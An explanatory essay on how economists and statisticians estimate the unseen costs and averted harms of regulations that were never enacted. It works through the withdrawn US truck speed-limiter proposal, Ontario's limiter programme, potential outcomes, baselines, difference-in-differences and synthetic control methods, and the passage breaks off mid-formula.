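# Estimating the unseen costs and harms of regulation that was never enacted

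## What stays unseen when a regulation is not enacted

Analysts judge a regulation by comparing what happens under it with what would happen without it. When a government considers a rule and then drops it, the outcome under the rule never occurs, so nobody observes the harm it would have prevented or the costs it would have imposed. Economists and historians have developed several ways of estimating both, which they use to assess past decisions not to regulate and rules still under debate.

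### A speed cap for trucks

In September 2016 two US agencies, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, proposed that every new truck and bus rated above 26,000 pounds carry a device limiting its top speed. Part of the trucking industry had asked for such a rule ten years earlier. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (Federal Register, 2016) left the speed open and gave estimates for three settings. A cap of 60 miles per hour would save 162 to 498 lives a year, a cap of 65 would save 63 to 214, and a cap of 68 would save 27 to 96. The agencies counted about 1,044 deaths a year between 2004 and 2013 in crashes where the heavy vehicle's own speed had probably made the outcome worse. By these estimates, a 65 mph cap would have prevented about 6 to 20 percent of those deaths.

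NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis And Initial Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (2016) explains the method behind these figures. Analysts first used crash records and observed travel speeds to model how the chance that a crash is fatal rises with the truck's speed. They then estimated how many fatal crashes had happened at each speed above the proposed cap, and used the model to predict how many of those crashes would not have been fatal had the trucks been travelling at the cap. This method holds the number of crashes fixed and changes only their severity. NHTSA knew this was incomplete, because slower trucks might hit fewer vehicles and faster cars might hit slow trucks more often. It could not estimate either effect reliably, though it believed the first was larger.

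The equipment would cost almost nothing, because new truck engines already contained the necessary electronics. The main cost would come from longer travel times. With a 65 mph cap, heavy vehicles would spend 46 million more hours a year on the road, which NHTSA valued at $17.50 an hour. At a 3 percent annual discount rate, the costs came to $659 million a year and the benefits, including savings in fuel and emissions, came to between $1.8 billion and $3.8 billion a year.

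The agencies nevertheless withdrew the proposal on July 24, 2025, in a Federal Register notice of the same title (2025). They found both the costs and the benefits too uncertain, and did not conclude that the costs were greater. Automatic emergency braking was spreading through the truck fleet and would prevent some of the same crashes, so it was unclear how many crashes to expect without the rule. Nobody had shown whether the cap would raise or lower the total number of crashes. Commenters had cited foreign studies reporting changes in crash rates after speed limiters were introduced, but the agencies could not tell whether the limiters had caused those changes or whether American drivers would behave the same way. The agencies also had objections that no estimate could settle, including that a federal cap would undercut the states' authority to set their own speed limits.

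The notice's argument from voluntary speed caps is also weaker than it looks, because such caps reduce both the rule's benefits and its costs, and give little indication of which is larger. The agencies observed that various operators already cap their trucks, partly to save fuel, and that withdrawing the proposal leaves every operator free to do the same. But a truck that already runs at 65 would add nothing to the rule's benefits or costs.

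To judge from the evidence alone whether it was right to drop the rule, one would need to know how many people die on American roads with the cap and how many die in the same years without it. One would also need matching pairs of figures for hours worked, freight delivered, congestion and the income of small trucking firms. The agencies had at most one figure from each pair.

### Bastiat's distinction

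The best-known description of this problem comes from the French economist and politician Frédéric Bastiat. In *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* (July 1850), he wrote that a law, like a habit or an institution, has a series of effects. People see the first, which appears together with its cause, but not the others, which come later. Bastiat thought a bad economist considers only the visible effect, while a good one also considers the effects that have to be foreseen.

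His example is a boy who breaks a window. The onlookers console the father by saying that glaziers, too, must live. The father pays six francs for a new pane, and everyone can see the glazier's gain. Nobody sees the shoes that the father would have bought with the money, or the shoemaker who would have sold them. Because the shoemaker loses the six francs that the glazier receives, the breakage does nothing for industry as a whole, and the father has only a window instead of a window and a pair of shoes.

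Bastiat used the argument mainly against government spending and trade restrictions, and writers on regulation have often used it to draw attention to the costs of rules. It also applies to their benefits. A motorist who survives because a truck was going 65 instead of 75 is as hard to identify as the shoemaker. Bastiat wrote that if a country really needs a hundred thousand soldiers for its security, he has no objection to paying for them, because the sacrifice buys a benefit, but he objected to counting the sacrifice itself as a gain.

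The broken window is also an easier case than most. The father would have spent his six francs on something else, so Bastiat could work out the size of the unseen loss by simple bookkeeping. Bookkeeping can't show how many people would have survived under a speed cap, because that depends on how drivers, carriers and other motorists would have behaved.

### What an observer sees in each of four cases

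A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if a different choice had been made. An *unseen cost* is an unobserved loss that a rule causes or would cause, such as a product never launched. *Averted harm* is harm that a rule prevents or would have prevented. There are four cases to consider, because a rule has both benefits and costs, and a government either enacts it or does not.

| | Benefits of the rule | Costs of the rule |
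|---|---|---|
| **Rule enacted** | Averted harm is invisible. The observer sees only the harm that remains. | Compliance costs are visible, at least in part. Missing products and firms are not. |
| **Rule not enacted** | The harm is visible. The part that the rule would have prevented looks like the rest. | Compliance costs and lost products never occur, so there is nothing to see. |

The United States is in the bottom row. According to NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026), 5,340 people died in 2024 in crashes involving trucks rated above 10,000 pounds, a wider class than the speed cap would have covered. Each death is recorded with a place and a time, but the records don't show which victims would have survived if the truck had been slower. Because the cap never came into force, no driver lost time to it. NHTSA had estimated that independent owner-operators might lose $54 million a year in income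 as work moved to larger companies, but nobody can say which of them would have lost income.

The Canadian province of Ontario, in the top row, has required most large trucks to limit their speed to 105 kilometres per hour (about 65 mph) since January 1, 2009. In *Evaluation of Ontario’s Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, Plonka, Byrne and colleagues (2018), researchers at the province's transport ministry, compared collisions on highways with a 100 km/h limit in the three years before 2009 and the three years from 2010. They measured the share of at-fault drivers who were at fault for speeding. That share fell by 72.7 percent among truck drivers and by 29.7 percent among drivers of all other vehicles, whom the law did not cover. If the truck drivers' share had fallen only as much as the other drivers' did, it would have ended up more than twice as high.

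The averted harm in Ontario exists only as that gap between a figure the ministry recorded and one it had to infer from other drivers, and there is no list of the motorists who were spared. The gap is also a rough measure, since it concerns a share of at-fault drivers rather than a number of crashes. The two groups of drivers were not much alike, because there were too few collisions to use a closer comparison, such as commercial vehicles that the law exempted.

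Some of the costs of Ontario's rule are visible. A driver or operator who breaks it typically pays a fine of 390 Canadian dollars, and a carrier can work out how much longer its trips take. But if somebody decided not to start a trucking business because slower trips would have made it unprofitable, that loss would not appear in any record. In other industries, this kind of loss can be much larger than the visible costs, because a rule may keep a whole product off the market.

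### Two ways to be wrong

A government that has to decide without seeing these things can make two mistakes. It can fail to adopt a rule that would have prevented enough harm to outweigh all its costs, or it can adopt a rule whose costs outweigh the harm it prevents. If the 2016 estimates were roughly right, dropping the truck speed cap was the first kind of mistake. If capped trucks would have caused enough additional rear-end collisions to outweigh the cap's benefits, adopting it would have been the second.

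Much of the writing on these mistakes concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. A refusal works like a ban on one product, so refusing a good drug corresponds to adopting a harmful rule, and approving a dangerous drug corresponds to failing to adopt a worthwhile one. Writers often call these mistakes "Type I" and "Type II" errors, terms taken from statistics, but they disagree on which is which. The article *Drug Evaluations* and a former FDA reviewer's essay for the Hoover Institution use "Type I" for approving a drug that is unsafe or ineffective. *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, by the economist Walter Williams (2018), uses it for rejecting or delaying a drug that is safe and effective.

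The confusion arises because a Type I error in statistics is the rejection of a starting hypothesis that is true, and a writer can start from either "this drug does not work" or "this drug is safe and effective". It matters because all three writers think the FDA is too cautious, yet one complains that the agency cares too much about Type I errors and another that it commits too many of them. It is clearer to say that a government fails to adopt a worthwhile rule or that it adopts a harmful one.

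### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a compact notation for the missing half of the comparison. Take a place, such as a country or a province, and an outcome Y, such as road deaths in a given year. Write Y(1) for the outcome with the rule and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Both are *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the rule in that place is the difference

Y(1) − Y(0).

If Y counts deaths and the rule saves lives, Y(1) − Y(0) is negative, and the averted harm is Y(0) − Y(1). Costs can be measured the same way, with Y counting hours on the road or products on sale.

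The place either has the rule or does not, so at most one of the two numbers can be observed. The other, as *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) puts it, "remains *counterfactual*". The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) traces the formal use of the notation to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments, and adds that until 1974 researchers studying nonexperimental data seem to have used symbols only for the outcomes they observed.

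*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) stresses that the obstacle is logical as well as statistical. Better crash records would measure Y(0) for the United States more precisely but would still contain no observation of Y(1). If the agencies' estimate for a 65 mph cap had held in 2024, Y(1) would have been roughly 5,130 to 5,280 deaths, compared with the 5,340 that occurred. This calculation assumes that every heavy vehicle on the road already had a working limiter, but the proposal covered only new vehicles, starting three years after a final rule.

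The agencies faced a harder problem in 2016 than the notation suggests, because they were estimating effects in future years, for which neither number existed yet. They had to project Y(0) as well, a projection analysts call the *baseline*. The doubts about automatic braking in the withdrawal notice are doubts about the baseline. Someone who looks back at the decision in 2040 will have the actual death counts and will need to estimate only what the cap would have changed.

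One place can never show both outcomes, so the evidence has to come from several places or groups of people, together with assumptions about how they resemble one another. We can observe Y(1) in Ontario, but it may differ from Y(1) in the United States. The evaluation in Ontario found no change in the share of large trucks struck from behind, which was about 10 percent before and after. That seems to answer one of the American agencies' main worries, but the result may not apply to US roads. Ontario's cap is just above the 100 km/h limit posted on its fast highways, while in more than half of the US states, some rural interstates have posted limits above every cap that the agencies considered. Cars there would overtake capped trucks at a greater difference in speed.

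The notation assumes that "the rule" means one thing. But the American proposal contained three possible speeds, and therefore three different Y(1)s, and a rule in force can differ from the rule on paper. In a later enforcement trial in Ontario, 48.2 percent of the speeding trucks that officers stopped had engines set to the legal 105 km/h. Plonka and colleagues took this as a sign of tampering, since a driver can, for example, enter a false tire size so that the engine registers a lower speed than the real one.

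The notation also assumes that one place's outcome does not depend on another place's rule. This may not hold for trucking, because trucks cross borders and Ontario's law applies to any large truck operating in the province, wherever it is registered. Without this assumption, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out, each of N units could have a different outcome under each of the 2^N ways of assigning the treatment among them. For fifty states, that is more than a quadrillion potential outcomes per state, only one of which can be observed.

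### The order of the work

An analyst therefore begins by specifying which rule is missing, where and from what date, and what to estimate. For a rule that was never enacted, this is usually the effect it would have had in places that did without it, the *effect on the untreated*. The choice of method depends on what evidence exists. If other places adopted the rule, the analyst can use their outcomes to estimate the missing one, either by combining them into a composite that resembles the place in question or by comparing them with it directly. If a ban or an exemption happened to expose some people to a policy but not others much like them, the analyst can compare the two groups. For products that never reached the market, the analyst needs a way to value goods that nobody bought. If no one has tried the rule, the analyst has to simulate it with a model and, for decisions long past, reconstruct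 from archives what officials knew and could have done. The analyst then tests each estimate for its own errors before comparing the harm the rule would have averted with its cost. People often weigh those two unequally even when the estimates are good.

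## Defining the missing rule and the effect to be estimated

An analyst has to make several choices before looking at any data. In *Econometric Causality* (2008), the economist James Heckman separates three tasks: defining a counterfactual, working out whether unlimited data would reveal it, and estimating it with the data at hand. The definition comes from theory and imagination, and partly from convention. He thinks some disputes over cause and effect arise because researchers don't keep these tasks separate, so a favourite method determines what they estimate.

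### The rule that was missing

People who argue about a dropped rule usually give it a single name, such as "the speed cap", even when the agencies had not yet settled its terms, as with the truck proposal. Someone judging the agencies' decision should pick the version the agencies would probably have adopted after comments and lawsuits, which may be weaker than anything they proposed, but someone designing a future rule can pick whichever version looks best.

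Evidence from places that have a rule doesn't settle this choice either. Austin, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Which Policy Works, and Where?*, point out that policies with the same aim and starting date can differ in their details, and they distinguish the average effect across all adopters from the effects of particular types of policy. Many studies record only whether a state has a law. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) shows that, for a state without one, such a study in effect estimates what would happen if the state received a version drawn at random from those in force in similar states. If half of those laws are strict and half are lax, the estimate describes an even mixture of the two, which no legislature would pass.

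The analyst also has to decide how well the authorities would have enforced the rule. Heckman observes that a policy often sets incentives, such as taxes or subsidies, and people then choose what to do. A law as enforced can therefore have a much smaller effect than it would if everyone complied. For example, a speed cap that would save 100 lives a year if every truck obeyed it might save 50 if half the drivers tampered with their limiters, as some drivers in Ontario apparently did. It would save fewer if the tamperers were the people who would drive fastest without the cap.

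The definition also needs a starting date and a horizon, the period over which the analyst counts effects. The American proposal covered only new vehicles, beginning three years after a final rule. If carriers replaced a tenth of their trucks each year, a cap that would eventually save 100 lives a year would save about 245 in its first ten years instead of 1,000. A short horizon can make such a rule look worse than it is, especially if most of the costs come early. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which covers proposed changes to the US Environmental Protection Agency's standards for oil and gas wells, for example, counts effects from 2027 to 2050, in 2024 dollars discounted to 2025.

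### The baseline

When a government drops a rule, an industry may write a voluntary code, victims may sue, and states or other agencies may pass their own rules. If 100 people a year would die with no protection at all, 70 die with the voluntary code and lawsuits that followed the dropped rule, and 50 would have died under the rule, then dropping it caused 20 more deaths a year, not 50. Cost estimates should also compare the rule with what happened instead, because the code and the lawsuits cost money too, and some of that spending might not have happened under the rule.

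It can also matter why the code exists. If companies wrote it only because they feared regulation, more people would have died if nobody had ever proposed the rule than if the government had proposed it and backed down. An analyst should leave the code in the baseline when judging the decision to back down, but take it out when judging the whole episode, including the threat.

In the United States, the main official guidance on baselines is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees regulatory analysis. OMB issued the circular on September 17, 2003 and replaced it with a new version on November 9, 2023. An executive order of January 31, 2025 directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did the following month.

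The change affected baselines less than one might expect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, compared the 2003 text with its draft replacement. In both, OMB encourages agencies to use a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without the regulation. The forecast should account for changes in markets and other regulations, compliance with existing regulations, and outside events that might alter the benefits and costs. Automatic braking, which made the truck agencies doubt their estimates, belongs in such a forecast.

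The draft's main change concerned rules that a statute requires. If Congress orders an agency to cap truck speeds and the agency chooses 65 mph, the agency can measure the whole effect of the cap by comparing it with a world without the statute. Or it can take the statute as given and measure only what its own choices add. The draft recommended this second comparison, which uses a "post-statutory" baseline, in certain circumstances. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give very different figures for the same rule.

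A no-action baseline can include regulation. In its 2026 analysis, EPA used as its baseline the requirements for oil and gas wells that would apply without the proposed changes. Relative to that baseline, EPA projected that loosening the requirements would increase both emissions and economic surplus (the gains to producers and consumers).

For an analyst looking back, the record already covers what happened without the rule, including whatever took its place. The analyst still has to specify how markets, technology and other rules would have developed with the rule in place.

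### Effects on adopters and on non-adopters

With the rule and the baseline settled, the analyst still has to say whose outcomes the estimate concerns. In the notation of potential outcomes, where Y(1) is the outcome with the rule and Y(0) the outcome without it, there are two main candidates:

Effect on the treated = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | adopted]

Effect on the untreated = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | not adopted]

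E stands for an average over the places named to the right of the vertical bar. The records contain Y(1) for adopters and Y(0) for non-adopters, so the analyst has to estimate the other outcome for each group. To study a rule that a place never enacted, the analyst needs the effect on the untreated, but most policy studies report the effect on the treated.

Difference-in-differences, one of the most popular methods, compares the change over time in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, outcomes among adopters would have changed by as much as they did among non-adopters. This assumption supplies the missing Y(0) for adopters, their outcome without the rule, but not the missing Y(1) for non-adopters, their outcome with it. *Transporting treatment effects from difference-in-differences studies* (Renson, Matthay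 and Rudolph, 2023) describes this limit as often under-recognized.

For example, an estimate of the minimum wage's effect in states that raised it helps those states decide whether to keep the increase. A state that didn't raise it can use the estimate only if the two groups don't differ in anything that alters the effect, such as the age of the population. *Generalized difference-in-differences* (2023) considers extending the method to the average effect on everyone, which requires estimating Y(1) for places that never had the policy, and warns that the necessary assumptions may be harder to justify. A newer method, synthetic interventions, estimates a non-adopter's missing Y(1) from the records of adopters, but it also needs assumptions about how the two are related.

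The size of the possible error is easy to see with invented numbers. Ten states have a million people each. Four of them adopt a rule that averts 8 deaths a year in each state, and in the other six it would have averted 3. A perfect study of the four adopters reports 8 deaths per million. Anyone who applies that figure to the other six concludes that they lose 48 lives a year by not adopting, when the true number is 18. The average effect across all ten states is

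(4 × 8 + 6 × 3) / 10 = 5,

which is also too high for the six. Better data from the adopters would not help, since the figure for them is already right.

Numbers like these could arise if the rule cuts deaths by 20 percent everywhere, but the adopters started with 40 deaths per million and the others with 15. It would then be correct to carry over the percentage but not the number of deaths. An effect can be the same everywhere on one scale and vary on another, so Renson and colleagues state their assumptions for a particular scale of measurement.

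More generally, the effect on the treated is larger than the overall average when people who would gain more are more likely to take part. Heckman and Edward Vytlacil illustrate this with a simulated population in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation* (2005). The average effect is 0.2353 among those who choose the treatment, 0.1574 among those who do not and 0.2000 overall. Applying the participants' figure to non-participants would overstate the effect by about half.

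Governments are less reliable than these simulated people, since the officials who choose a rule are mostly not the ones who gain from it. A law may pass most easily where few firms would have to change anything, and fail where a large and dangerous industry has the most influence. Then the error runs the other way:

| | Deaths averted per million, four adopters | Deaths that the rule would have averted per million, six non-adopters | Average of all ten | Error for non-adopters if one carries over the adopters' figure |
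|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopters gain more** | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 too high |
| **Adopters gain less** | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 too low |

Adopters' costs can also understate what other states would have paid, because states may be more likely to adopt a rule where compliance is cheap. Before applying a figure from one place to another, an analyst therefore needs to find out why some places adopted the rule and others did not.

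### Evaluating a rule, moving it and forecasting a new one

Heckman and Vytlacil distinguish three problems of increasing difficulty. The easiest is to evaluate a policy in the place that had it, as the Ontario ministry did with its speed limiter law. The analyst needs a comparison group and some reason to believe the comparison is fair, such as parallel trends, but does not need to know why the policy worked. If everyone is subject to the policy at once, however, there is no comparison group, and the usual methods for estimating treatment effects are of little help.

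Applying the result to a new setting requires further conditions. In Heckman and Vytlacil's framework, the policy must leave the background characteristics of the setting unchanged, a condition they call autonomy. Unmeasured influences on the outcome must also be unrelated to the measured characteristics (exogeneity), or the analyst has to forecast how that relationship differs in the new setting. Finally, the new setting must lie within the range of past data, unless the analyst extrapolates with an assumed formula. American highways with much higher speed limits fall outside the range of Ontario's data.

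Renson and colleagues examine a case of this kind. From July 30, 2018, a federal rule banned smoking inside US public housing. Researchers had measured nicotine in the air of New York City's public housing before and after the ban, and compared the readings with those from buildings whose tenants received a different housing subsidy. This difference-in-differences comparison can estimate the effect in New York. To estimate the effect nationwide, Renson and colleagues reweight the result using survey data, including whether residents smoked at home. The reweighting is valid only if the unmeasured differences between the two groups of New York households do not change the size of the ban's effect. This assumption is uncomfortable because researchers choose difference-in-differences when they suspect such unmeasured differences.

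The hardest problem is forecasting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. The analyst has to describe the new policy in terms of something that has already varied. Heckman and Vytlacil take an example from the economist Jacob Marschak, who considered a tax on wages in a country that had never had one. If a worker who earns 100 and pays 20 in tax behaves like a worker who earns 80 untaxed, existing differences in wages show how people would respond to the tax. Environmental economists use the same reasoning to predict the effect of a park entrance fee from what visitors already spend on travel.

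NHTSA's calculation for the speed cap also worked this way, since it treated a truck that a limiter holds to 65 mph as equivalent to one whose driver chose 65. This approach adds the assumption of *policy invariance*, which means that the policy may change who does what, but a given action by a given person has the same outcome however it came about. Heckman and Vytlacil call the forecasting problem "intractable" when a policy has components that the analyst cannot relate to anything in past data.

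There are two ways around this problem. Heckman (2022), in lecture slides also titled *Econometric Causality*, notes that a demonstration programme can supply the missing experience by trying the policy. Otherwise the analyst needs a *structural model*, which describes how consumers and firms make decisions and can simulate their response to a new rule. Economists used one to study a "bill-shock" proposal that would have made mobile carriers warn customers nearing their usage limits. Such models have a reputation for strong assumptions. Heckman and Vytlacil reply that simpler methods avoid those assumptions only by answering a narrower question, and need very similar ones when used to forecast.

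### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known challenge to policy invariance in 1976. He argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy reflect decisions people made while they expected that policy to continue. When the policy changes, so do the decisions, and the old relationship may no longer hold. His argument applied to the historical link between high inflation and low unemployment. If a government deliberately raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect higher prices, and the fall in unemployment would not last.

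The same thing can happen with a safety rule. A carrier that expects a speed cap on new trucks has a reason to buy extra trucks just before the deadline and to keep its old ones longer. Past replacement rates would then overstate how quickly the cap spreads. Once the cap applies, shippers may send some freight by rail, which would take trucks off the road and prevent crashes that NHTSA counted as unavoidable. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect errors in both directions but no estimate of their size.

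A related problem is that results from a few adopters may not hold if many more adopt the rule. Heckman points out that policy invariance also rules out social interactions and market-wide effects. If one state capped truck speeds, carriers could route some trips around it. They could not do that if every state had a cap, so the effect per state could change with the number of states that adopt one.

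Some relationships are more likely than others to hold under a new regulation. How much damage a truck does at a given speed depends largely on physics, which a regulation would not alter, but how often trucks crash depends on what drivers and companies decide. Analysts who build structural models try to estimate things they expect to stay fixed, such as the value people place on their time, and then recalculate the decisions under the new rule, though they may be wrong about what stays fixed.

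### A checklist for published estimates

Official analyses have often been weak on these points. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, scored US agencies on how well they described present and future conditions without a proposed rule. The average score for 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 was 2.4 out of 5. Four rules scored zero because the baseline was unclear or absent, and 15 scored one, which suggests that the agency asserted a baseline without evidence.

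A reader can put these questions to any estimate of what a missing rule would have done:

- Which text does the estimate assume, including its numerical limits and exemptions? "Stricter regulation" is too vague to have an effect.
- Does it assume that everyone complies? If not, where does the compliance rate come from?
- When does the rule start, how fast does it reach everyone it covers, and in what year does the counting stop?
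- What does the world without the rule contain? Look for voluntary codes, lawsuits, other governments' rules and technology that was coming anyway.
- Do the benefits and the costs refer to the same text, dates and baseline?
- Whose outcomes did the researchers study? If they studied adopters, do they explain why those places adopted the rule, and why it would have worked similarly elsewhere?
- Do they carry over a number, such as deaths per million, or a percentage, and why?
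- If nobody has tried the rule, what past variation stands in for it, and does the rule fall within that range?
- Which behaviour does the estimate hold fixed, and who would have had a reason to change it?

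## Using places that adopted a rule to reconstruct one that did not

Researchers can observe outcomes under a rule only in places that adopted it, but there may be no single adopter that resembles the place that did not. *Synthetic control* addresses this by combining several places into a composite. Economists first used the method for the reverse problem, estimating how an adopter would have fared without its policy, and it is easiest to follow in that case.

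### How to build a synthetic control

Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. No single Spanish region matched its economy well, so they combined two. Without terrorism, this synthetic Basque Country had an income per person up to 12 percent higher than the real one. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2007), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller set out the general procedure and applied it to a tobacco programme in California.

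The analyst begins with a *donor pool*, the set of places from which to build the composite. When the missing outcome is Y(0), the outcome without the policy, every donor has to be a place without the policy or anything much like it. The composite's outcome in year t is a weighted average of the outcomes of the J donors:

synthetic Yₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + w_J Y_Jₜ

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, which keeps the composite within the range of the donors' figures. If a state has more smoking than any donor, no permitted weights can match it, and the analyst sees a bad fit. An ordinary regression might extrapolate beyond the donors' range without any such warning.

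A computer then searches for the weights that make the composite most like the real place before the policy. It minimizes the distance

√[(X₁ − X₀W)′ V (X₁ − X₀W)]

where X₁ lists the place's characteristics, including some of its past outcomes, X₀ lists the same things for each donor, W contains the weights, and V sets how much each characteristic counts. Analysts often choose the V that gives the closest match to past outcomes. None of this requires data from after the policy, so they can settle the design before they know what it will show. Once the policy begins, its estimated effect in each year is the gap between the real place and the composite.

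Matching on past outcomes also helps with characteristics that nobody measured. Abadie and colleagues describe the outcome without the policy, for place i in year t, as

Yᵢₜ(0) = δₜ + θₜZᵢ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here δₜ is a shock common to all places, Zᵢ stands for measured characteristics such as income, and μᵢ for unmeasured ones such as local attitudes to smoking. θₜ and λₜ are the strength of their effects in year t, and εᵢₜ is random noise. Difference-in-differences requires λₜ to be the same every year, so that unmeasured characteristics always shift the outcome by the same amount. Synthetic control lets their effect change. If a composite follows the real place closely through many years of such changes, it probably has a similar μ. Over a few years it might match by luck, because noise offsets a difference in μ. Abadie and colleagues show that the average error is close to zero if the number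 of periods before the policy is large relative to the size of the noise.

### Proposition 99

In November 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and put much of the money into health care, anti-smoking education and advertising. It also prompted many towns to pass clean-air ordinances. Cigarette sales in California fell afterwards, but they had already been falling faster than elsewhere. By 1988 people in the rest of the country were buying about 27 percent more cigarettes per person than Californians, so the average of the other states was a poor estimate of what Californians would have bought without the law.

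Abadie and colleagues used annual cigarette sales from 1970 to 2000. They dropped from the donor pool four states that had started their own large tobacco programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 states. They matched on cigarette prices, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. Only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received any weight.

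Sales in this synthetic California stayed very close to sales in the real one until 1988, and then the two diverged. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than they would have without Proposition 99. The reduction averaged almost 20 packs a year from 1989 to 2000, or about 25 percent.

An earlier regression study estimated a reduction of 14 packs by 1997, compared with 24 in the estimate by Abadie and colleagues. The earlier study compared California with the rest of the country, including states such as Massachusetts that had passed similar laws, which probably made the effect look smaller. The newer estimate could be too high because its sales figures come from tax records. A Californian who drove to Nevada for cheaper cigarettes would have lowered California's sales figure and raised that of Nevada, one of its donor states.

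The study has only one treated state, California, and the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty don't apply, so Abadie and colleagues used *placebo tests*. They pretended that each of the 38 donor states in turn had adopted the programme in 1988, built a synthetic version of that state, and measured the later gap between the two. If states with no programme often showed gaps as large as California's, California's gap could easily be due to chance.

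Some states produce large gaps because no composite fits them. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales in the pool every year before 1988, and its average squared error in those years was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. The fair comparison is therefore the ratio of each state's squared error after 1988 to its squared error before. California's ratio, about 130, was the largest of the 39 states. The chance of picking the state with the largest ratio at random is 1/39, or 0.026, which serves as the p-value. The p-value can't fall below one divided by the number of places. With 13 donors and the place being studied, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or 0.07.

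Analysts can also test a composite by pretending that the event happened earlier. In an appendix on German reunification, Abadie and colleagues moved the date from 1990 to 1980. West Germany and its synthetic composite stayed close after the false date, which suggests that the gap they found after 1990 did not come from a badly built composite.

### Turning the method round

For a non-adopter, the missing number is Y(1), its outcome with the rule. The donors therefore have to be adopters, and the result is an effect on the untreated. Suppose that non-adopter U and adopters A and B have the following death rates, and that none of them had the rule in the first two years.

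| Deaths per 100,000 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (rule from year 3)** | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| **B (rule from year 3)** | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| **Synthetic U: ⅔ A + ⅓ B** | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| **U (no rule)** | 10 | 12 | 13 |

Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 reproduce U exactly in both early years:

⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 14 = 10 and ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 16 = 12.

Applying these weights to year 3 gives an estimated death rate in U under the rule of ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 13 = 9 per 100,000. U's actual rate was 13, so the rule would have averted 4 deaths per 100,000.

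The arithmetic is the same as for California, but the analyst must also assume that the mixture of A and B that resembled U without the rule would have resembled U with it. Abadie and colleagues did not need this assumption, because they fitted their weights to years without a tobacco programme and applied them to donors that still had none. Here the analyst fits the weights to years without the rule and applies them to outcomes under it.

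The rule might not have had the same effect in U as in A and B. Suppose it is a speed cap that prevents only crashes caused by speeding trucks, and that it averted 4 deaths per 100,000 in both A and B, which would otherwise have had 11 and 17. If U has little truck traffic, perhaps only 1 of its 13 deaths per 100,000 came from such a crash, and the cap would have lowered the rate to 12 instead of 9. U's rates for the first two years could be 10 and 12 in either case, so the analyst cannot tell from a perfect fit before the rule whether the cap would have averted 1 death per 100,000 or 4.

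### Synthetic interventions

Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020), in *Synthetic Interventions*, worked out conditions under which the weights do carry over, a question that Abadie had listed as open. They assume that the outcome of place n at time t under policy d is

Yₜₙ(d) = uₜ(d) · vₙ + noise

where d is 1 with the rule and 0 without it. The list vₙ contains the place's hidden traits, such as how much truck traffic it has, and uₜ(d) says how much each trait matters at that time under that policy. The dot means that one multiplies each trait by its importance and adds up the results. The policy can change how much a trait matters, but each place's traits stay the same with or without it.

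If some set of weights rebuilds U's traits from those of the adopters, so that v_U = Σ wⱼvⱼ, then

uₜ(1) · v_U = Σ wⱼ [uₜ(1) · vⱼ]

The left side is U's expected outcome under the rule, which nobody observed. The right side is the weighted average of the adopters' expected outcomes under the rule, for which the analyst has records. The same weights therefore reproduce U's expected outcome with or without the rule.

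The argument also requires that the adopters vary enough for some combination of them to have U's traits, and that the hidden traits account for any connection between a place's choice of policy and its outcomes. The records from before the rule must also reflect every trait that matters under it, which is the hardest condition to meet. If truck crashes and other crashes always rose and fell together, we could not tell from the early records which places had many trucks. But if freight boomed in one year and slumped in another, places with many trucks would show larger swings, and weights fitted to those years would match U's truck traffic too.

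The estimator of Agarwal and colleagues has three steps:

1. Put the adopters' outcomes from before the rule in a table, with a row for each period and a column for each adopter. Break the table into its main patterns, keep the strongest few and discard the rest as noise. Then regress U's own early outcomes on what remains to get the weights, which in this version may be negative and need not sum to one.
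2. Apply the weights to the adopters' outcomes under the rule, and average the results over the T₁ periods after it began.
3. Calculate a 95 percent confidence interval as the estimate ± 1.96 × σ̂ × ‖ŵ‖ / √T₁, where σ̂ is the typical error of the fit before the rule and ‖ŵ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

If the analyst keeps both patterns in the invented example, the first step gives the same weights as before, 2/3 and 1/3. But the third step gives an interval of zero width, because a perfect fit makes σ̂ zero. Two years of data don't justify certainty that the answer is 9. The formula relies on long records and a correct model, and it accounts only for the noise.

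Agarwal and colleagues also offer a test of whether the weights can carry over. It measures how far the patterns across donors after the change fall outside the patterns they showed before:

τ̂ = ‖(I − PP′)Q‖²

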